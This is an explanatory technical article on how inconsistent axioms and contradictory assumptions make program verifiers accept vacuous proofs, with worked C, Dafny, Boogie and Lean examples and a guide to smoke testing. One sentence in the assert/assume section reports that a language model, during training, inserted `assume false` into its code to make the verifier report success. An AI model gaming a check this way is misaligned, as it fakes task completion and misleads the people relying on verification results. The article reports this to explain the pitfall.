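# Inconsistent axioms and contradictory assumptions in program verification

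## How a contradiction makes every goal provable

Program verification means proving, with mathematical logic, that a program meets a written specification on every input it can receive. A program verifier automates much of the proof. WP, a plug-in of the Frama-C platform, verifies C programs, and the SPARK tool-set verifies programs written in a subset of Ada. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier. Dafny and several other tools first translate the program into Boogie, a small intermediate language that has a separate verifier.

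The user of a verifier annotates the program with goals, which the verifier has to prove, and premises, which it may use in its proofs. An axiom is a premise that the verifier accepts without proof, such as a fact of arithmetic or a property of the hardware. An assume statement is a premise also accepted without proof, which holds from one point in the code onwards. In a function's contract, the precondition (what callers must ensure) is a premise inside the function and a goal at each call, while the postcondition (what must hold when the function returns) is a goal inside the function and a premise for the caller.

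A set of statements is inconsistent, or contradictory, when its members cannot all be true together. A verifier can prove any goal from inconsistent premises, even one that the program violates. Such a proof is vacuous because it would succeed whatever the goal was. The verifier reports success just as it would for a real proof, so the user has no sign that anything went wrong.

### The principle of explosion

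The principle of explosion is the rule that anything follows from a contradiction. It can be derived in only two ordinary inference steps. Let $P$ be any statement and $Q$ any goal, even one unrelated to $P$.

1. $P$ is a premise.
2. $\neg P$ (not $P$) is also a premise.
3. $P \lor Q$ ($P$ or $Q$) follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true as soon as one of its halves is.
4. $Q$ follows from lines 2 and 3: at least one half of line 3 holds, and line 2 rules out $P$.

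The goal $Q$ first appears at line 3, where the rule allows any statement. Replacing $Q$ with $\neg Q$ in the same four lines gives a proof of $\neg Q$.

A second explanation is closer to how automatic provers work. A goal follows from premises when it is true in every model of them, meaning every interpretation that makes all the premises true. Contradictory premises have no model, so there is no model in which the goal is false, and the goal follows. "Paraconsistent" logics give up some step of the derivation so that a contradiction does not prove every goal, but mainstream verifiers do not use them. Their solvers use classical logic, in which a contradiction does prove every goal, as it also does in the constructive logic at the core of proof assistants such as Lean and Coq.

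Small examples are easy to produce. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) wrote a specification in B, a method for developing software from formal specifications, in which a natural number $v$ equals both 0 and 1. They added the assertion $0 = 1$ and noted that most B tools would give the result the status "100% proven". In a short Lean file, arthurpaulino (2024) declared the axiom $2 + 2 = 5$, derived false from it using the theorem $2 + 2 = 4$, and then proved both $5 - 2 = 2$ and $5 - 2 = 3$. The second equation is true, but its proof has the same form as the proof of the first. The effect also occurs in working software. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for proofs about programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. One unsound rule in the checker lets a false fact into a proof, and a few sound steps from that fact can then refute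 any condition.

### The shape of a verification condition

A verifier turns the annotated program into one or more verification conditions and passes them to a prover. Barnett and Leino's *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs* defines a verification condition as a logical formula that, if valid, guarantees that the program meets its specification. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation, meaning for every value of the program's variables and every reading of the symbols that the premises leave open.

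Jackson, Schanda and Wallenburg (2013), in *Auditing User-Provided Axioms in Software Verification Conditions*, give the form that the SPARK tool-set produces:

$$S \land U \land H \Rightarrow C$$

Here $S$ stands for the tool's axioms, $U$ for the user's axioms, $H$ for the hypotheses from the program and its annotations, and $C$ for the conclusions to prove. Boogie's conditions have more structure, with extra premises about types, but they too are implications with the axioms and assumptions on the left and the goal on the right.

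An implication $A \Rightarrow B$ is false only when $A$ is true and $B$ is false. If $A$ is unsatisfiable, meaning that no interpretation makes it true, this cannot happen, so the implication is valid whatever $B$ is. Replacing $B$ with $\neg B$ or with the constant false leaves it valid.

The verifier is working as specified when it accepts such programs. Boogie's language reference calls a program "vacuously correct" if its axioms and preconditions are unsatisfiable. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) gives the first formal semantics for a significant subset of Boogie, and its definition of correctness has the same consequence. A procedure is correct if every execution that starts in a state satisfying the precondition and the axioms runs without failing. With contradictory axioms there are no such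 states, so every procedure passes. The paper's main contribution is a method that produces, for each run of Boogie, a machine-checked proof that the translation into a verification condition was faithful. This removes translation bugs as a source of false confidence, but not contradictory axioms, since a faithful translation of them is still a valid formula.

### The rules for assert and assume

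To see how an annotation in the middle of a program ends up on the left or the right of the implication, one has to look at how a verifier computes the formula. Most work backwards with weakest preconditions. For a piece of code $S$ and a condition $Q$, the weakest precondition $wp(S, Q)$ is the least demanding condition on the state before $S$ which guarantees that $S$ does not fail and that $Q$ holds if $S$ finishes. The lecture slides of the University of Washington's *Reasoning about Programs II* give these rules, among others:

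$$wp(\texttt{assert } C,\; Q) = C \land Q$$
$$wp(\texttt{assume } C,\; Q) = C \Rightarrow Q$$
$$wp(x := E,\; Q) = Q \text{ with } E \text{ in place of } x$$
$$wp(S_1; S_2,\; Q) = wp(S_1,\; wp(S_2, Q))$$

For a function with precondition $P$, body $S$ and postcondition $Q$, the formula to prove is $P \Rightarrow wp(S, Q)$. An assert statement with condition $C$ requires $C$ to hold in addition to everything that comes later. An assume statement with condition $C$ weakens the obligation, because what comes later has to hold only where $C$ does.

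Take a program of three lines, with nothing to prove at its end (so $Q$ is true):

```
x := 3;
assume false;
assert x == 4;
```

If we work backwards, the assert yields $x = 4 \land \text{true}$, which is $x = 4$. The assume turns this into $\text{false} \Rightarrow x = 4$, which is true for every $x$. The assignment leaves this unchanged, so the weakest precondition of the program is true, and the verifier accepts the claim that 3 equals 4. Without the assume, the weakest precondition is $3 = 4$, and the proof fails, as it should.

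If the assert comes before the assume, the computation gives $x = 4 \land (\text{false} \Rightarrow \text{true})$, which simplifies to $x = 4$. The assignment turns this into $3 = 4$, so the verifier rejects the program. `assume false` therefore makes every goal after it provable but does not affect the goals before it. Two statements `assume P` and `assume not P`, even a hundred lines apart, have the same effect without the word false. They produce $P \Rightarrow (\neg P \Rightarrow Q)$, a valid formula that expresses the four-line derivation above.

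Barnett and Leino also describe the two statements in terms of executions. An execution ends in error if it reaches an assert whose condition is false. If it reaches an assume whose condition is false, it ends in what they call infeasibility, and the verifier disregards it. A program is correct if none of its executions ends in error. A false assumption therefore can't make a program incorrect, and `assume false` makes the verifier disregard every execution that reaches it.

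A verifier can encode contracts with the same two statements, using an assume for the precondition at the start of a function and an assert for the postcondition at the end. At a call, it asserts the called function's precondition, gives arbitrary values to whatever that function may change, and assumes its postcondition. A contradiction can therefore come from an assumed precondition or postcondition as well as from the axioms.

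Verifiers insert `assume false` themselves when they handle loops. They rely on an invariant, a condition that holds before every iteration. The verifier asserts the invariant before the loop, gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, and assumes the invariant for those values. One path then leaves the loop and continues with the rest of the program. The other path runs the loop body once, asserts the invariant again and stops at `assume false`. This second path is there only to check that one iteration preserves the invariant, and because the starting values were arbitrary, the check covers every iteration. Without `assume false`, as Parthasarathy and colleagues point out, the verifier could also have to prove the function's postcondition on this path, even though the loop may not have finished.

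An `assume false` annotation written by a user or a language model makes the proof unsound. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reproduces a training transcript in which a model put `assume false` into its own code. The verifier reported success, but a separate audit of the code's text rejected it.

### What the solver answers

The prover behind most program verifiers is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether some interpretation makes a given formula true. It has no notion of a goal. To find out whether a goal follows, the verifier asks whether it could fail: it negates the verification condition and submits the negation. For the SPARK formula this is

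$$S \land U \land H \land \neg C$$

in words, all the premises hold and the conclusion doesn't. Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, in *No Smoke without Fire*, explain the three possible answers for Frama-C's WP:

- "Satisfiable" means that the premises can hold while the goal fails. The solver can sometimes supply the values for which this happens, and they serve as a counterexample.
- "Unsatisfiable" means that no such case exists, so the goal follows from the premises. This is the answer the user hopes for.
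- "Unknown" means that the solver could not decide, or ran out of time or memory. The goal stays unproved.

The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore counts as success, even when it results from a contradiction in the premises. The formula is unsatisfiable if $\neg C$ contradicts sound premises, which is a real proof. It is also unsatisfiable if $S \land U \land H$ is unsatisfiable by itself, in which case adding $\neg C$ changes nothing.

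A second query can distinguish a real proof from one that depends on contradictory premises. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to reason with the SMT solver Z3, includes a puzzle of twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people. The trained model submitted the premises with a hypothesis and then with its negation, and Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" both times, which can't happen if the premises are consistent. The model then submitted the premises alone, and they too were unsatisfiable. Smoke tests, which try to prove false at chosen points in a program, use the same idea, but they can miss a contradiction because the solver may return "unknown".

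### Two contradictions worked through

Users often write axioms to help a solver with multiplication of variables, which automatic provers handle badly. Suppose a program divides by $x \cdot x$ at a point where $x$ is never zero, but the solver cannot prove that the divisor is nonzero. If the developer adds the axiom that $x \cdot x > 0$ for every integer $x$, the division verifies. But the axiom also applies to $x = 0$, where it gives $0 \cdot 0 > 0$. Since $0 \cdot 0 = 0$, it follows that $0 > 0$, which is false.

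Elsewhere in the same program stands a function that takes an integer $n$ and returns $n + 1$. By mistake its postcondition promises $n + 2$. Writing $r$ for the result, the verification condition is

$$(\forall x.\; x \cdot x > 0) \,\land\, r = n + 1 \;\Rightarrow\; r = n + 2$$

and the solver receives the axiom together with $r = n + 1$ and $r \neq n + 2$. Without the axiom, $n = 10$ and $r = 11$ satisfy what remains, so the solver can answer "satisfiable" and the mistake comes to light. With the axiom, the solver only has to try $x = 0$ to reach $0 > 0$ and answer "unsatisfiable". The values of $n$ and $r$ play no part. The verifier reports that the function meets its contract, though a call with 10 returns 11 where the contract promises 12. Any caller may then use the false promise as a premise. Had the developer written that $x \cdot x > 0$ for every integer $x$ other than zero, the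 division would still verify and the counterexample would come back.

The other example needs no axiom. Blanchard and colleagues wrote a C function that takes an integer $x$ and returns it unchanged. Its contract has two preconditions, $x < 0$ and $x > 0$, and a postcondition according to which the result is 42. WP accepts it and prints "Proved goals: 3 / 3". The condition for the postcondition amounts to

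$$x < 0 \,\land\, x > 0 \,\land\, r = x \;\Rightarrow\; r = 42$$

No integer satisfies the left side. The value $-5$ fails the second precondition, 5 fails the first, and 0 fails both. Even 42, the only input that would make the postcondition true, is not a legal input.

The C function does meet its contract, because its preconditions permit no calls, so no permitted call can return anything but 42. If verified code did call it, the verifier would have to prove both preconditions at the call. With sound premises in the caller, that proof would fail and reveal the error. This check never happens if nothing in the verified code calls the function, as with a program's entry point. The bad axiom has no comparable safeguard, because axioms are accepted without proof, and the function it "verifies" can be called and returns the wrong number.

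### Wrong axioms and inconsistent sets

An axiom can be false without being contradictory. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official reference manual, warns against axioms that are "inconsistent with one another, or just false". The difference affects how much a proof that relies on such axioms still establishes.

Jackson and colleagues note that axioms often record facts about the environment in which a program runs. Suppose one axiom is that a temperature sensor's readings are always between 0 and 100, and the program uses each reading as an index into a table with entries 0 to 100. The verifier proves that the index is always in range. In reality the sensor returns 255 when it is broken, and the program then reads outside the table, so the verifier has proved a claim that is false of the running program.

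However, this axiom does not make every goal provable. It has a model (let every reading be 50), so the verifier cannot derive that the reading is 7 or that 3 equals 4. A proof that relies on the axiom shows that if readings stay between 0 and 100, the index stays in range. An engineer can check that condition against the sensor's data sheet and find the error. When the premises are inconsistent, no situation can satisfy them, so the engineer learns nothing from the conclusion.

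The two faults also need different checks. Inconsistency depends only on the statements themselves, so a solver can search for it, though it may not find it. Logic alone cannot establish whether a consistent axiom describes the world correctly.

A false axiom can produce a contradiction when combined with a true statement. If the sensor driver's contract specifies that a broken sensor returns 255, then on any path where the program has found the sensor to be broken, the premises include both "the reading is 255" and "the reading is at most 100", so every goal on that path becomes provable. Similarly, the axiom about $x \cdot x$ produces a contradiction because the solver's rules for multiplication imply that $0 \cdot 0$ is 0. If the solver treated multiplication as an unknown operation, the axiom would be harmless, since an operation that always returns 1 satisfies it.

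A consistent set of statements can also become inconsistent when a further premise is added. Jaeger and Hardin describe specifications that contain both $P \Rightarrow Q$ and $P \Rightarrow \neg Q$, which are consistent only as long as $P$ is false. For example, one axiom might state that a motor's speed is 0 in maintenance mode, and another, written by someone else, that it is 5. Both are true of a machine that never enters maintenance mode, and proofs about normal operation are unaffected. But in a function whose precondition requires maintenance mode, every goal is provable.

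## Where contradictions enter and how far they spread

A reviewer looking for a contradiction can start with the function being verified and work outwards. The reviewer would first check the function's precondition and assume statements, then the contracts of the functions it calls, the lemmas it uses and its loop invariants, and finally the axioms it shares with the rest of the program and those built into the verifier.

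### Preconditions

A contradictory precondition makes only the proof of its own function vacuous, and a call can reveal it, because the verifier has to prove the precondition there. Here is the C function that requires both $x < 0$ and $x > 0$ again, reduced to its precondition and given a caller:

```c
//@ requires x < 0 && x > 0;
int f(int x) { return x; }

int g(void) { return f(5); }
```

To verify `g`, WP has to prove $5 < 0$ and $5 > 0$. The first proof fails, and no other argument to `f` would satisfy both conditions. The error message points to `g`, although the mistake is in the contract of `f`.

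This safeguard depends on a call in verified code. There is no such call for `main`, and often none for interrupt handlers or a library's public functions. The call must also be reachable. If the premises in `g` already contradict each other before the call, WP can prove $5 < 0$ too, so the contradiction in `g` hides the other one.

Some tools look for unsatisfiable preconditions even when nothing calls the code. According to AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team*, GNATprove, the current proof tool for SPARK, can warn about preconditions that are always false. *OpenJML* (Cok, 2014) describes a Java verifier that, after a successful proof, checks whether any feasible path leads to the method's exit and to each assertion. The VerCors test file *Refute* (2017) contains an uncalled method with the precondition `1==0`. Its header gives "Fail" as the expected verdict, although the web page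 that displays the file lists the example as one that should verify.

Calling a function doesn't expose a contradiction between its precondition and the condition of one of its cases. ACSL, the annotation language of Frama-C, lets a contract distinguish several cases, called behaviors, each with its own condition. Blanchard and colleagues wrote a function that requires $x < 0$ and has a behavior for $x > 0$ in which the result is 42. WP proves this behavior because the case can't occur. A call with $-5$ raises no error, since the caller has to prove only the precondition and not the condition of each behavior. The damage is small, because the behavior guarantees only that the result is 42 if $x > 0$, which implies nothing about a negative $x$. But whoever writes such a case presumably means it to apply to some input.

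### Assume statements

An assume statement affects every goal after it on the paths that run through it, including the function's postcondition. Callers see only the contract, so they have no way to expose it. OpenJML's *Assume Statements*, a page of the tool's tutorial, shows a search for a zero in an array, which amounts to this:

```java
for (int k = 0; ; k++) {
  //@ assume 0 <= k < a.length;
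  if (a[k] == 0) return k;
}
```

The verifier accepts the method as if every array access were in range. The assumption is harmless for arrays that contain a zero. But suppose the array holds a single 3. In the first iteration $k$ is 0 and the assumption holds. In the second, $k$ is 1 and the assumption is $0 \le 1 < 1$, which is false, so the verifier ignores this execution. The real program reads `a[1]` and crashes. If the array is empty, the assumption is already false in the first iteration, so the verifier ignores every run on an empty array.

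According to the tutorial, an assumption such as `i < 0` can also contradict a condition that comes from the method's precondition. A reviewer therefore has to compare each assume statement with everything the verifier already assumes at that point.

The verifier accepts such statements, but a later step may reject them. Dafny's reference manual recommends `assume false` as a debugging aid for finding slow assertions, and describes it as safe during development because the final compilation steps reject it. A project that only runs the verifier, as one might for a file of pure mathematics, lacks that protection.

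### Postconditions of functions without code

For a function with a body, the verifier has to prove the postcondition, so a contradictory one normally produces an error. A bodyless function has nothing to check its postcondition against. Blanchard and colleagues give this example, in which `incr` is an external function:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures *p == \old(*p) + 1; */
void incr(int *p);

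//@ ensures \result == 42;
int main(void) {
  int x = 0;
  incr(&x);
  return x;
}
```

The `assigns` clause lists the memory that a function may change. According to the first line of its contract, `incr` changes nothing. According to the second, the value that `p` points to is one higher after the call than before. Write $x_0$ for the value of `x` before the call and $x_1$ for its value afterwards. WP then has three premises about them:

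- $x_0 = 0$, from the assignment in `main`
- $x_1 = x_0$, because `incr` changes no memory
- $x_1 = x_0 + 1$, from the postcondition

The last two give $x_0 = x_0 + 1$, hence $0 = 1$, so WP proves that `main` returns 42. With the correct clause, `assigns *p`, the second premise disappears. Only $x_1 = 1$ remains, and WP fails to prove $x_1 = 42$.

The verifier assumes the postcondition at the call, so the contradiction affects everything after that point. If `main` asserted `x == 7` before calling `incr`, that assertion would still fail. Goals on a branch that doesn't call `incr` are also unaffected.

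The damage can also spread beyond `main` in a form that is harder to recognize. If `main` were an ordinary function called by others, each caller could assume that it returns 42 once WP had accepted it. That assumption is false if `incr` really increments, but it is consistent, so a search for contradictions in the caller would find nothing, even though the caller's proof depends on one.

Other tools have bodyless functions under different names. In Prusti, a verifier for Rust, the programmer can mark a function as trusted, and Prusti then ignores the body and assumes that its contract holds. Prusti's *Trusted functions* shows a trusted function with the postcondition `42 == 23`, which lets its caller prove `1 == 2`. Verus, another Rust verifier, uses the marker `external_body`, and its *Calling unverified code from verified code* warns that a wrong specification can undermine the tool's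 guarantees.

Such contracts can be hard to locate. According to Verus' *assume_specification*, the `assume_specification` directive attaches a contract to a function defined elsewhere, and can be in a different module or even a different package from that function. Verus entirely ignores functions marked `external`. Verified code can't call such a function, so programmers often wrap it in an `external_body` function. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* points out that the wrapper's contract then also contains assumptions about the hidden function.

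A postcondition of false can be correct. The C function `exit` ends the program and never returns, so Blanchard and colleagues specify it with `ensures \false`, and the verifier can rightly ignore the code after a call to it. Code after an infinite loop can be ignored for the same reason. The reviewer has to check that the function never returns, because if it does, a contract that no result can satisfy is as harmful as the one on `incr`.

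### Lemmas stated without proof

A lemma in Dafny looks like a function whose only purpose is its postcondition. The user calls it where a proof needs the fact. If the lemma has no body, Dafny accepts the fact unproved:

```dafny
lemma {:axiom} SquarePositive(x: int)
  ensures x * x > 0

method M() {
  SquarePositive(3);
  assert 9 > 0;       // a real proof
  SquarePositive(0);
  assert 1 == 2;      // verifies
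}
```

If the same false claim is stated as an axiom, the solver can apply it to 0 without any call, whereas a lemma applies only to the values that the user passes in. The call with 3 yields $9 > 0$, which is true, and the call with 0 introduces the contradiction. A wrong lemma can therefore stay in a file for years without affecting any proof, as long as nobody calls it with a value for which it is false.

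After a call, the verifier can use the lemma's postcondition to prove any later assertion in the method. Dafny's manual recommends the form `assert X by { ... }`, mainly for speed, because it makes the facts inside the braces available only for proving `X`. This also keeps a contradiction from spreading, provided `X` is true. If the braces contain `SquarePositive(0)` and `X` is `1 == 2`, the verifier proves `X` and then uses it as a premise for the rest of the method.

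Dafny warns about some missing proofs. In one question in its FAQ, a user's lemma contained a `forall` statement, which is used to prove a claim for all values of a variable, but the statement had no body. The lemma verified with a warning. It failed to verify once the user added an empty body, because Dafny then had to check that the body established the claim. The answer describes functions and lemmas without bodies as "unproved assumptions in your program", which the verifier doesn't flag.

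### Loop invariants

A contradictory loop invariant differs from the entry points so far because ordinary verification reports it, though in a way that is easy to misread:

```c
/*@ requires n >= 0; */
void count_up(int n) {
  int i = 0;
  /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
      loop invariant i > n;
      loop assigns i; */
  while (i < n) i++;
  //@ assert i == 77;
}
```

The verifier has to prove both invariants before the loop starts. The second is $0 > n$ at that point, and the proof fails. It would fail for any contradictory invariant, since no starting state can satisfy one. But the verifier still assumes both invariants inside and after the loop, where they contradict each other, so it "proves" that each iteration preserves them and that `i` ends up as 77.

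The successful goals in and after the loop carry no information, but a user who sees one failed goal and several successful ones will naturally conclude that the function is nearly done. Blanchard and colleagues observe that buggy, still unproved loop specifications often introduce inconsistencies of this kind.

Dafny also accepts a loop without a body, so that users can check the code after it first. Here the check on entry is not enough:

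```dafny
var i := 0;
while i < 10
  invariant i == 0
assert false;   // verifies
```

The invariant holds at the start. With no loop body, Dafny has nothing to check for preservation, so after the loop it assumes the contradictory facts $i = 0$, from the invariant, and $i \ge 10$, from the loop having ended. Dafny warns only that the loop has no body. Writing the missing body exposes the problem, since no body can keep $i$ at 0 and also end the loop.

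### Global axioms

A global axiom belongs to no function, so there is no call at which anyone has to justify it and no body to compare it with. A normal verification run never exposes a contradictory one. Efremov (2017), in *ACSL by Example*, a mailing-list message about the collection of specified C functions of the same name, reported a case from published material. Version 14.1.0 of the collection described a function `Count(a, m, n, v)`, the number of times that the value `v` occurs among the array elements `a[m]` to `a[n-1]`. In shortened form, two of its axioms were:

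```c
axiom Empty: n <= m ==> Count(a, m, n, v) == 0;
axiom Hit:   a[n] == v ==>
             Count(a, m, n+1, v) == Count(a, m, n, v) + 1;
```

Both hold for all values of the variables. `Empty` covers sections of the array with no elements. `Hit` extends a section by one element that equals `v`, and it looks right as long as one pictures a section that starts at `m` and grows to the right. But nothing prevents $n$ from being smaller than $m$. Take $m = 0$ and $n = -1$, and let `a` point just past a variable with the value 5, so that `a[-1]` is 5:

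1. `Empty` gives `Count(a, 0, -1, 5) == 0`.
2. `Empty` also gives `Count(a, 0, 0, 5) == 0`.
3. `Hit` gives `Count(a, 0, 0, 5) == Count(a, 0, -1, 5) + 1`.

Together they imply $0 = 1$, and WP proved it. Efremov suggested adding the premise $m < n$ to `Hit` and to its companion axiom for elements that differ from `v`. This removes the contradiction, but $m \le n$ would be better. With $m < n$, the axioms shown here no longer determine the count for a section of one element, so they don't determine it for longer sections either.

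Errors in axioms can be much more trivial than this. Jackson and colleagues examined the code of the Tokeneer ID Station, a secure-entry system that the US National Security Agency commissioned as a research project. One of its axioms contained `S_3` where the author had meant `St_3`. A compiler would normally reject an undeclared name, but the axiom language treated `S_3` as another variable that could take any value, which made the axiom inconsistent.

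An inconsistent axiom can affect any proof in which the tool includes it. In the SPARK tool-set that Jackson and colleagues used, each program unit (a function, procedure or package) has its own axiom file, and the tool adds the whole file to every verification condition of that unit. A bad axiom written to help prove one difficult verification condition is therefore available in the proofs of all the others in that unit.

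### The verifier's own axioms

A verifier also needs axioms for things its solver doesn't know, such as sequences, memory or the types of the source language. They don't appear in the user's files. An invented pair in the syntax of Boogie shows how they can go wrong:

```
axiom (forall s: Seq :: Length(s) >= 0);
axiom (forall s: Seq, n: int ::
         Length(Drop(s, n)) == Length(s) - n);
```

`Drop(s, n)` removes the first `n` elements of a sequence. If a sequence has two elements and $n$ is 5, the second axiom gives a length of $-3$, which the first axiom excludes. The second axiom should require $n$ to be between 0 and the length. The `Count` axioms and the axiom about $x \cdot x$ have the same defect, because each is true for the values its author had in mind but its quantifier also covers others. Trying an axiom on zero, on negative numbers and on values just outside the intended range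 is an easy way to review it.

A contradiction in a tool's own axioms can affect any project that uses the tool, and its users have no reason to suspect it. Jackson and colleagues expected such contradictions only very rarely, although one of their problems came with over 300 tool-supplied axioms. Blanchard and colleagues found soundness bugs in WP, especially in its standard logic library, "which contains many axioms". They have since turned most of these axioms into lemmas or justified them with Coq. Dafny's axioms for sequences have also been inconsistent.

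### Statements that clash only in combination

In most of these examples a careful reader could find the fault in a single contract or group of axioms. Blanchard and colleagues also show a contradiction between two statements that are both harmless alone:

```c
/*@ axiomatic Ax {
      logic integer A reads \nothing;
      axiom Positive: A >= 0;
    } */

/*@ requires A < 0;
    ensures \result == 42; */
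int h(void) { return 0; }
```

`A` is a constant that exists only in the specification. The axiom is consistent on its own, since `A` could be 5. The precondition is also consistent on its own, since `A` could be $-1$. Without the axiom, WP would reject `h` for returning 0 instead of 42. With the axiom, no value of `A` satisfies both assumptions, so WP accepts `h`.

The contradiction exists only inside `h`. Proofs of other functions use the axiom without the precondition, so they are unaffected, and verifying a caller of `h` would fail because it would require a proof of $A < 0$. In a real project, the axiom might be in a header file and the function in a module by another author, so it makes sense to read a precondition alongside the global axioms about the same symbols.

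Two axioms can clash in the same way, and then no call will reveal it. In an industrial SPARK program that converts floating-point numbers to integers, Jackson and colleagues found these two axioms about rounding up, where $k$ is the largest representable floating-point number:

$$\forall x.\; x \le k - 1 \Rightarrow \mathit{ceil}(x) \le x + 1$$
$$\forall x.\; x \le k - 1 \Rightarrow -k \le \mathit{ceil}(x)$$

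If, for example, $k = 100$ and $x = -102$, the first axiom requires the result to be at most $-101$ and the second requires it to be at least $-100$, which is a contradiction. Each axiom can be satisfied on its own, since ordinary rounding satisfies the first and a function that always returns 0 satisfies the second. They conflict because they limit $x$ from above but, by mistake, not from below.

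### Axiom scope in verifiers and proof assistants

An SMT-based verifier includes the axioms in scope in the formula it gives the solver, whether or not the proof uses them. Adding one bad axiom can therefore make failing proofs succeed throughout the file.

Lean and Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq) work differently. A finished proof is a term that a small kernel checks, and it can depend on an axiom only by referring to it, either directly or through another definition or theorem:

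```lean
axiom bad : ∀ x : Int, x * x > 0

theorem right : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
theorem wrong : 3 = 4 := absurd (bad 0) (by decide)

#print axioms right   -- no axioms
#print axioms wrong   -- bad
```

The theorem `right` is as trustworthy as it would be in a file without `bad`. Even if an automatic proof procedure uses the axiom without the user requesting it, the proof term still refers to it, and `#print axioms` lists it. Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command does the same. A reviewer who finds a bad axiom in a large Lean development can therefore tell which theorems depend on it and keep the rest.

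An unproved lemma in Dafny is somewhere between the two. As in Lean, the user has to call it, but after the call the solver can use its postcondition as a premise for any goal.

| Entry point | Proofs it can spoil | Do callers expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The body of that function | Yes, at a reachable call in verified code; not if no verified code calls the function |
| Assume statement | Everything after it in the function, including the postcondition | No |
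| Postcondition of a bodyless function | Everything after each call | No |
| Lemma without proof | Everything after a call with arguments for which it is contradictory | No |
| Loop invariant | The loop and everything after it | No, but the check on entry to the loop fails |
| Global axiom | SMT-based verifier: any proof in its scope. Lean and Rocq: only theorems that depend on it | No |
| Built-in axiom | Any proof in which the tool includes it, in every project | No |

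## Testing for contradictions by trying to prove false

Ordinary verification reveals only some contradictions. A user can search for the others with smoke tests, in which the verifier tries to prove false at a chosen point in the program. A sound verifier can't prove false from premises that can all hold at once, so if the proof succeeds, the premises at that point contradict one another.

### The procedure

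Smoke testing takes four steps:

1. Choose the points in the program to test.
2. At each point, add false as a goal. In ACSL, Frama-C's annotation language, this is `//@ check \false;`.
3. Run the solver on the new goals with a short time limit.
4. Read the results the opposite way from usual. The test fails if the solver proves false, and passes if it doesn't.

A smoke test gives the solver the premises and the negated goal as usual, but the negation of false is true, which adds nothing, so the solver checks only whether the premises are satisfiable. The answer "unsatisfiable" proves that no execution satisfying the annotations reaches the tested point in the program. "Satisfiable" would prove that the premises are consistent there, but on large projects the solver usually times out, so the test is inconclusive.

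Tools report a pass when they fail to prove false. According to Frama-C's *wp manual 33.0 Arsenic*, WP prints "Failed" if any prover proves false, and "Passed" if the provers answer "unknown" or run out of time. The manual calls this "best-effort verification" and warns that users can never be sure their annotations are free of inconsistencies. "Passed" therefore means only that the provers found no contradiction within the time limit.

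WP runs smoke tests only when given the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. With this option, Blanchard and colleagues got "Proved goals: 3 / 4" and "Smoke Tests: 0 / 1" instead of a full pass for the C function that requires both $x < 0$ and $x > 0$, along with a warning that points to the function's definition. They also tested the program in which `incr` is specified to change no memory and yet add 1. Two tests failed, one for the call to `incr` and one for the `return` statement after it, so a single mistake can cause several alarms.

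### Checking false without assuming it

The test must not become a premise in proofs about the code after it. In ACSL, WP tries to prove P for both `assert P` and `check P`, but only `assert P` makes P a premise in later proofs, whether or not WP proved it.

For ordinary assertions, the first behavior is useful. An assertion of $C$ followed by a goal $Q$ requires $C \land Q$, which is equivalent to $C \land (C \Rightarrow Q)$. A verifier can therefore prove $C$ first and then use it to prove $Q$. If $C$ is false, however, the second part becomes $\text{false} \Rightarrow Q$, which is valid for any $Q$:

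```c
int x = 3;
//@ assert \false;   // not proved
//@ assert x == 4;   // verifies
```

The first assertion stays unproved, as it should when the premises are consistent, but it hides the mistake in the second. Another `assert \false` below them would also verify, wrongly suggesting that the premises are contradictory. If `check \false` replaces the first assertion, WP rejects `x == 4`.

Some specification languages have no counterpart to `check`. AdaCore warns that if a SPARK program asserts the same property twice in a row, GNATprove reports the second assertion as proved even when the first is not. Someone who writes `pragma Assert (False)` by hand as a smoke test should therefore insert only one at a time and remove it before the real verification run.

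A tool also has to keep smoke test results separate from its ordinary results. Why3 is a platform that passes proof goals to many different provers, and its smoke detector transforms a goal. In *smoke detection in ide*, an entry in Why3's issue tracker, the developers discuss how to stop a successful proof of the transformed goal from making the original goal appear proved. One suggestion is a separate status, "inconsistent if reachable". WP similarly marks a contradictory precondition as "False if reachable" and the other annotations at an unreachable point as "Valid but Unreachable".

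### Where to put the tests

A single test at the end of a function is not enough. This function has no contradiction of its own, but suppose that `g` is a bodyless function with a contradictory postcondition:

```c
//@ requires n >= 0;
int f(int n) {
  int r = 0;        // A
  if (n > 10)       // B
    r = 1;          // C
  else {
    g();            // D
    r = 2;          // E
  }
  r = r + n;        // F
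  return r;         // G
}
```

The solver could prove false at G only by showing that no path leads there. The path through C is possible, so the test passes, even though everything the verifier proves about the path through E is vacuous. For example, the verifier would accept a contract for `f` that specified a result of 1000 for every $n \le 10$.

Tests therefore belong wherever new premises come in:

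- at the start of a function, where the precondition joins the global axioms
- at the start of each case of an ACSL contract, where the condition of the case joins the precondition
- at the start of a loop, where the invariants come in
- at the start of each branch, where the branch condition comes in
- after each call, where the postcondition of the called function comes in
- after each assume statement

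An assignment needs no separate test. It changes the value of a variable but doesn't rule out any execution, so the point after it is reachable exactly when the point before it is.

WP uses this fact to save tests. It represents a function as a control-flow graph, in which each program point has an arrow to the points that can come directly after it:

```
          entry
            |
        A: r = 0
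            |
      B: if (n > 10)
        /       \
  C: r = 1    D: g()
       |         |
       |      E: r = 2
        \       /
       F: r = r + n
            |
       G: return r
```

WP always tests the entries of functions and loops. It also tests every other reachable point unless that point is "protected", meaning that every point directly before it passes on protection. The entry passes on protection, and so does any assignment that is tested or protected. Branches and calls don't, because the branch condition or the called function's postcondition could contradict the earlier premises.

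| Point | Comes directly after | Protected? | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| entry | – | – | yes |
| A | the entry | yes | no |
| B | an assignment (A) | yes | no |
| C | a branch (B) | no | yes |
| D | a branch (B) | no | yes |
| E | a call (D) | no | yes |
| F | two assignments (C and E) | yes | no |
| G | an assignment (F) | yes | no |

Four tests replace eight. With the bad postcondition on `g`, only the test at E fails, so the user can go straight to the call.

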